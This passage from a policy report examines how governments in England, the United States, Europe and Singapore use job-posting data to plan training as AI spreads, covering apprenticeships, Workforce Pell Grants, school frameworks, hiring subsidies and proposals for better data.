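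Government departments used the 2024 ranking to help choose priority occupations in manufacturing, the creative industries and finance, according to Skills England's *Skills Needs Assessments* (2026). For the digital sector, officials searched job advertisements directly for occupations that require many digital skills and for those that digital companies advertise most, and experts then removed irrelevant ones. To project demand, officials assumed that employment in these occupations would grow until 2035 at the digital sector's average rate from 2011 to 2024. Most of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

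Skills England's *Annual skills report 2026* (2026) projects that demand for priority occupations will grow by nearly a quarter in ten years. When a department projected that a priority occupation would shrink, Skills England entered zero growth instead, which can only have raised that figure. For example, if two occupations have 100,000 workers each, and one gains 20,000 while the other loses 20,000, total employment stays the same, but under this rule it appears to rise by 10 percent. Planners therefore cannot use the projections to see whether AI might reduce the number of jobs in a priority occupation. Skills England also warns against using the digital figures for detailed decisions.

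In June 2026 Skills England was also testing an early version of SkillsCompass, which compares online job advertisements with the agency's occupational standards. These are official descriptions of what a competent worker knows and does, and apprenticeships and technical qualifications follow them. The tool suggests skills for experts to consider adding to the standards. The Chinese evidence supports this use of postings best, and experts can reject odd results.

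Faster data will not help much if courses are slow to change. Camden (2026) reports in *Frustration at Skills England's apprenticeship review slowdown* that Skills England planned to review more than 700 apprenticeships by August 2026 but had published only 267 revised assessment plans by late October.

Skills England can recommend an apprenticeship, but ministers decide whether to fund it. In November 2026, they refused to fund a new apprenticeship in fraud prevention that the agency had recommended, according to *Fraud apprenticeship denied funding amid specialist standards squeeze* (Camden, 2026). In *Government's unpicking apprenticeship deal with employers*, Crawford-Lee and Bourne (2026) complain that government, rather than employers, now leads apprenticeships. Both work for organisations involved in apprenticeship training, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the fraud case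 supports their point about who decides.

Most people starting one new AI apprenticeship in England were existing employees. Skills England approved the course, for AI and automation practitioners, in December 2025, and 500 people had started it by April 2026. According to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026), 86 percent of them had already worked for their employer for more than a year. At most about 70 were recent recruits, so the course may have improved many people's skills but opened few first jobs. It is too soon to know whether it raised anyone's pay.

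### Short courses and federal grants in the United States

On 1 July 2026, the United States extended Pell Grants, which help students on low and moderate incomes pay for college, to short job-training courses. Under the final rule in the Federal Register's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), courses must last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks and include 150 to 599 hours of teaching. Each course needs approval from the state's governor and then from the US education secretary. The largest grant is $1,260 for an 8-week course and $4,310 for a 14-week one, according to an analysis cited in ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026).

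Courses must prepare people for "high-skill, high-wage, or in-demand" work. Congress left the first two terms undefined and the third vague, so the states' own definitions now affect who gets federal money. Gates (2026) scanned all 50 states for *Workforce Pell* and found that 19 consider wages when deciding which occupations are in demand. Ohio, for example, considers only occupations whose median wage is at least 80 percent of the state median, so a college in Columbus could find thousands of local postings for a low-paid job and still be unable to call it in-demand. The National Governors Association's *Workforce Pell an Overview for Governors* (2026) suggests that states regularly analyse current regional postings, along with projected effects of AI and gaps in the supply of workers.

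Pennsylvania gives postings a smaller role. The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Initial Occupation Selection Methodology* describes the main tests officials used to reduce the full list of occupations to 19.

| Test | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 150–599 hours | Licence rules or existing courses |
| Median entry-level wage | At least $23,475 a year | State wage data |
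| Projected demand | At least 100 a year | State workforce board's list |
| Recognised credential | Yes | Licence rules, or credentials named in Lightcast postings |
| Employers' demand for the credential | Among the 1,000 most-requested skills | Lightcast postings, for reference only |

Officials used postings mainly to check that employers recognise a certificate. This is reasonable, although US research on credentials found little relationship between whether employers list a credential in a posting and whether they hire people who have it.

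Most of the 19 occupations are in health care, transport, construction and repair. Computer user support is the only computing job, and no occupation on the list mainly involves building AI. The list also includes home health and personal care aides, although low pay in personal care helps explain why one WorkAdvance programme in Ohio raised earnings so little. The wage threshold of $23,475 is only 150 percent of the poverty level for one person, which is low enough to leave many low-paid jobs eligible.

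The programme has stronger checks on results than most, requiring at least 70 percent of students to complete a course and at least 70 percent to find a job. However, according to EdTrust (2026), an education advocacy group, governors certify these rates for the first three years, and the federal government will verify them only after the 2029–30 award year. ABC News quotes a researcher who says many states struggle to track job placement.

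A further test requires that a course's fees be no higher than its "value-added earnings", defined as former students' earnings, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 percent of the poverty level. If nursing assistants who took a course earn $30,000, the course passes as long as it charges no more than $6,525. But the test has no comparison group, so a course can pass without having raised its students' pay, for example if the same people would have earned $30,000 working in shops.

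Few courses have qualified so far. When the programme opened, only 12 states had a process for colleges to apply, according to NPR's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* (2026). By the end of August, the federal government had approved a course for emergency medical technicians in Iowa and one for medical assistants in Indiana, and dozens of others were waiting. A course must have run for a year before it can qualify, which keeps out hastily designed courses but makes the grants slow to fund training in new AI tools.

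### Information for planners in Europe and Singapore

The European Union agency Cedefop publishes data from online job advertisements in a public tool called Skills-OVATE. National and regional governments decide what colleges teach, so any check on whether the data improved a course has to happen at that level.

Based on the data, Cedefop suggests that vocational training gives workers abilities that keep their value as AI spreads, but it acknowledges that the recent recovery in vocational jobs may not last. The vocational share of job advertisements has only returned to its 2019 level, which is a better reason for governments to protect vocational courses than to move many students into them.

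Singapore addresses workers more directly. SkillsFuture Singapore, the government's skills agency, publishes a regular report on the skills that growing industries want. The agency's *SSG Launches Interactive Dashboards on Jobs and Skills Data* (2025) describes public dashboards that people can use to plan their training. The government also subsidises courses and gives adult citizens credit to spend on them, so workers often make the final choice of course.

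The Institute for Adult Learning's *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change* (2026) compared seven job roles in Singapore and the United States using about 15.3 million postings from 2020 to 2025. Studies like this can show workers which skills employers mention more often, but not whether training in those skills would benefit them.

Singapore's government also surveys employers about hiring. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Job Vacancies Report 2025*, academic qualifications were not the main factor for 79.6 percent of vacancies, up from 78.8 percent a year earlier. The survey is a useful check on the degree requirements in postings, although it too records employers' intentions rather than whom they hired.

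### Adult training and the case for following employers

The case for short, employer-aligned courses is strongest in adult training, where a course can finish within a few months of a job posting. A bookkeeper with a family can rarely take three years off to study. Skills England reports that employers want courses lasting days or weeks. In April 2026 it published ten short "apprenticeship units" in AI, digital, construction and engineering skills. Three units on AI leadership take 30 hours each.

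The rapid spread of AI skills into jobs such as marketing supports this approach, because an experienced marketing manager may need only a short course to keep up.

The long skill lists in AI postings are evidence against relying on a 30-hour unit, because it covers only a small part of what employers want from a new recruit. Skills England cites a global estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI skills raise pay by 56 percent, more than twice the premium that Bone and colleagues found in British postings. Neither figure measures how much a short course raises someone's pay.

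Apprenticeships avoid part of this problem because they last longer and include paid experience. The number of young people starting one in England has fallen by 40 percent in ten years, and politicians of several parties want to raise it. But in *Getting young people into apprenticeships is not enough*, written for the Sutton Trust, an education charity, Huband-Thompson (2026) argues that too many young apprentices face poor training, weak support and financial hardship. If so, a government that counts only how many people start could spend more without producing many more skilled workers.

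### Universities and skills that last

A university needs about four years to redesign a three-year degree and produce its first graduates. Supporters of broad foundations argue that no current list of tools can guide a course for that long. The alternative is to teach what Skills England calls "no regret" skills, which are valuable now and will probably remain so, such as communication, critical thinking and analysis.

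Postings partly support this view. Skills such as Python have stayed in AI postings much longer than the names of particular products, and AI employers also ask for social and problem-solving skills. However, almost any advertisement can ask for "good communication", and drafting with AI makes such phrases even easier to add, so their frequency is weak evidence of how much employers value these skills.

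The main evidence against relying on foundations alone is that employers advertise higher pay for particular AI skills and increasingly want experience from early-career staff. A graduate who reasons well but has never used an employer's software may not get an interview. A short master's degree that teaches current tools can reduce this risk. In the United States, the number of master's graduates in AI software fields rose by 17 percent between 2023 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while enrolment in computer science was weakening.

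Chowen (2026), in *Employers training apprentices won't get a 'free-for-all'*, reports that Suella Braverman of Reform UK said her party would pay for skills training by cutting university courses if it formed a government. The share of British AI postings that ask for a formal qualification is falling, but employers still ask for one far more often in AI postings than in others. Cuts to computing or statistics courses could therefore reduce the supply of people for the jobs the policy is meant to fill.

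### A framework for schools

Schools have the longest delay between teaching students and sending them into the job market. A child who starts kindergarten in 2027 will finish high school in 2040, and many of the products named in today's postings will have disappeared by then.

In February 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and aiEDU (2026) released *Which Skills Matter Now?*, a framework for US schools based on labour market data. aiEDU is a non-profit that helps schools teach about AI. According to THE Journal's *Report Explores How AI Is Reshaping Foundational Workforce Skills* (2026), the framework sorts the competencies pupils learn into those that teachers should deepen, transform, sharpen or apply differently. The two organisations argue that AI changes what it means to master a skill as well as which tools people use.

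The approach keeps existing subjects but changes how schools teach them. A maths teacher might spend less time on long calculations and more on judging whether a computer's answer is plausible. aiEDU's *AI Readiness in Action* similarly defines an AI-ready student as one who can combine knowledge of core subjects with AI and with durable skills such as teamwork and critical thinking. Keeping the subjects is sensible for schools, because pupils need some knowledge of history or chemistry to notice an AI system's mistakes.

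Postings are an incomplete basis for such a framework, however. Employers leave out skills they take for granted, including much of what schools teach, such as reading and basic arithmetic. A school that gave each skill time in proportion to its mentions in postings would probably teach too little of both. Labour market data also do not show how children learn. Pupils may need to do many routine calculations themselves before they can judge a computer's answer, even if no employer will ever pay them to do such calculations.

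Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses, supported the work with $1 million, according to aiEDU. That is a reason to test the framework independently, though it does not make the framework wrong. Schools could compare the progress of pupils in classes that adopt it with the progress of similar pupils elsewhere, without waiting for the pupils to start work.

Many schools face the more immediate problem of setting clear rules for AI use. Stanford HAI reports that four in five US high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, but only half of middle and high schools have a policy on it, and just 6 percent of teachers call those policies clear. Schools can write clear rules for homework this term without a labour market forecast.

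### First jobs and full employment

Better courses cannot help much if employers will not hire the people who complete them. Governments can make first jobs and work experience cheaper or easier for employers to provide. England has a £240 million programme in which mayors will help to recruit more apprentices, although Mellor (2026) reports in *Healey’s apprenticeship brokerage misses 28m people* that it excludes half the population. Other governments could pay employers directly. There is a sound economic reason for such payments, because an employer that trains a beginner risks losing them to a competitor.

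The posting evidence for acting now is a modest recent fall in the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely. But the New York Fed team found that junior and senior postings in AI-exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. Evidence on employment is just as divided. Semafor compares a Stanford analysis, which found that early-career jobs in AI-exposed fields fell by 4.8 percent in a year, with a study by the company Ramp, which found that entry-level employment grew by more than 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI.

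Subsidies also pay for some jobs that employers would have created anyway. Suppose a city offers $5,000 for each graduate hired, and employers hire 100 graduates instead of 80. The city spends $500,000 on 20 extra jobs, or $25,000 each. The subsidy would still be too small for Tarn Valley Foods, where a graduate analyst costs $45,000 more in the first year than the remaining work is worth. A government might get better value by paying only for hires above an employer's usual number, though it would still pay growing firms for hires they had already planned.

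Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, would put full employment first. In a November 2026 essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he argues that workers get better offers, pay and conditions when jobs are plentiful. His argument fits the evidence that retraining helped most in years when employers struggled to recruit.

In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling proposes using revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and other services that are needed but underfunded. He prefers this to a universal basic income because the jobs would provide useful work and direct help to people who need it. As an illustration, he suggests funding or subsidising 20 million jobs at $75,000 each, or $1.5 trillion a year. He estimates that the plan, even with several other benefits added, would cost about $1 trillion less than leading proposals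 for a basic income.

The fall in total postings since 2022 gives some reason for concern about overall demand for workers. But US payrolls show no widespread job losses so far, and the posting studies estimate only how occupations exposed to AI have changed relative to others. Sperling accepts that the effects of AI are uncertain and wants policies that governments can expand if losses grow. The cost of these policies would depend heavily on whether AI produces the revenue he expects.

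His example of care work also shows how postings can mislead. The United States has about 1.5 million workers who support people with disabilities, and around 40 percent leave within a year, partly because pay is low. Employers would need about 600,000 recruits a year just to replace those who leave. A planner who saw the resulting postings might open more training places, even though higher pay would keep more workers in their jobs and reduce the number of postings. Indiana guards against this mistake by considering job retention when it ranks occupations.

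### Who bears the cost of a wrong signal

When a course trains students for jobs that do not appear, the students usually lose the most. Sydney Webb, a 26-year-old bartender whom ABC News interviewed, paid a $255 registration fee for an eight-week nursing assistant course in North Carolina, plus the cost of equipment, a background check and an exam. She also worked half as much while she studied. A grant can cover fees, but students do not get their time back. Some critics also worry that students who use Pell Grants for short courses will have less left for a degree, because the grants have a lifetime limit of 12 semesters.

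The wrong training costs more the longer it lasts. An adult who spends eight weeks learning an outdated tool can try something else that year, but a student who chose the wrong specialist degree may have lost several years' wages. School pupils have the least choice, because adults decide what they study. Colleges may be left with staff and equipment they cannot use, and taxpayers share the loss when public money paid for the course.

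Employers risk much less, because they can advertise for a skill and then hire nobody. Governments could share the risk more fairly by asking employers for something firmer than a posting. In February 2026, Skills England announced a faster route for new training that major investment projects need. One condition is that employers make credible commitments to recruit. A similar condition would suit expensive specialist courses, but it would work less well for small firms, which often cannot predict whom they will need in a year.

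### How public bodies could improve the data

The most useful improvement would be to link postings to the people hired. Officials could then see how many postings led to a hire, whether those hired had the skills listed, and whether employers that stopped asking for degrees hired more people without them.

US states will soon have to collect some of the necessary records. The Data Quality Campaign (2026), which promotes better education data, explains that from 2029 states must check whether students with the new grants found work related to their course or a comparable good job. For this, they will need to know people's occupations as well as their wages. US employers already report new hires to state agencies, so a state could ask them to add each recruit's occupation and the posting's reference number. This would create extra work for employers and require strong protection for personal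 data, so a trial with large employers would be a sensible start.

Public skill lists would make it easier to compare studies. Skills England's *Simpler shared system for describing skills needs launched* announces a UK skills classification that is free for anyone to use. It contains 3,343 occupational skills linked to 21,963 tasks, according to CDI's *Skills England publishes UK Standards Skills Classification*. Skills England also plans a list of AI skills. If researchers used the same list, they could find out how much of the gap between the two UK measures of AI demand comes from different definitions. Skills England would need to keep every dated version so that researchers did not mistake the effect of a revision for a change in demand.

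Governments also need to know which firms use AI. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower surveys firms about this, and PwC reports that in early 2026, 18.9 percent were beginning to redesign jobs and 13.9 percent were creating new AI roles. If officials repeated such a survey and linked it to each firm's postings and payroll, researchers could compare hiring before and after a firm adopted AI, without having to guess the adoption date from its postings. A confidential survey is better for this purpose than a disclosure rule like Ontario's, which can inflate the count of AI postings.
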